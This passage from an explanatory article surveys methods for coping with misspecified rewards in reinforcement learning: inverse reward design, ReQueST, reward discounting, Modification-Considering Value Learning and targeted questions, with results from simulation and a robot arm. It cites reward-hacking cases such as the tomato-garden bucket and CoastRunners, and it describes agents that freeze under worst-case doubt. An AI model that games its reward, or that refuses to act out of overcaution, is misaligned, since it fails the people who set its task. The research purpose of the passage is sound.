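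Much of the protection may come from this clean experience. When the researchers held the predicted reward fixed after the initial training and stored every transition without checking it, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In a version of Leike and colleagues' tomato garden, the method worked only because the researchers gave the agent a simulation in which the bucket could not make dry tomatoes count as watered.

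The method detects new sources of reward but doesn't detect penalties that the reward leaves out. If the delivery cart's reward counts only seconds, a near miss at full speed earns exactly the predicted −1, so the program stores it without a check. Opryshko and colleagues say the method would also miss a fault like the one in CoastRunners if the agent had already learned to value the targets.

### Too much doubt

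The worst-case rule can leave an agent unable to act. If the wet patch fills the corridor and there is no detour, crossing scores −220 in the worst case and standing still for the full 200 seconds scores −200. The cart therefore stays where it is, even though there is a 95% chance that the water doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Singha found that an agent with λ above 10 explored less and might not reach the goal efficiently.

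Designers can't solve this by adding more candidate rewards. A larger set is more likely to include the true reward, but each addition can lower a route's worst-case score and never raise it, so the agent finds fewer routes acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that agents would need to ask the designer questions.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to limit the number of questions their robot asks. The robot learns from demonstrations, then checks which task features the person controlled consistently. A person might carry a mug well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance to people, and shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in that distance. After five questions in simulation, this method scored 13% higher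 than standard questioning.

The method also recovered the true reward better in a study with 12 people, and telling participants which feature to watch improved the result further. Some participants disliked judging one feature in isolation. In simulation, answers about a single feature could eventually make the learned reward worse, because they contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

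### What the methods need, and trials on hardware

| Method | What it needs in advance | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Candidates that include a good approximation of the true reward, and a model of the situations the designers had in mind | Grid world |
| ReQueST | A model of how the environment responds, and people who can recognize danger | Simulated navigation, driving and 3D worlds |
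| Uncertainty-aware reward discounting | Several value estimates, and annotators who disagree where the reward is wrong | Grid worlds and two simulated walking robots |
| Modification-Considering Value Learning | Experience without reward hacking, and a way to simulate policies | Grid worlds and three simulated robots |
| Targeted questions | A list of features that might matter | Simulated robot arms, a user study and a real arm |

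Only the method that uses targeted questions was tested on a physical robot. Merker and colleagues had a robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen, with a reward for staying away from the stove and a cat and for not pointing the blade at the cat. All the learning took place offline with a model of the kitchen, and the arm carried out only the finished movements.

In the user study, people also judged simulated movements, because showing them arbitrary movements on a real arm would have been dangerous. A safety filter would have removed the danger but left participants with only acceptable behaviour to judge. Merker and colleagues cite work showing that a reward learned from only acceptable examples assigns too high a value to behaviour that people would reject.
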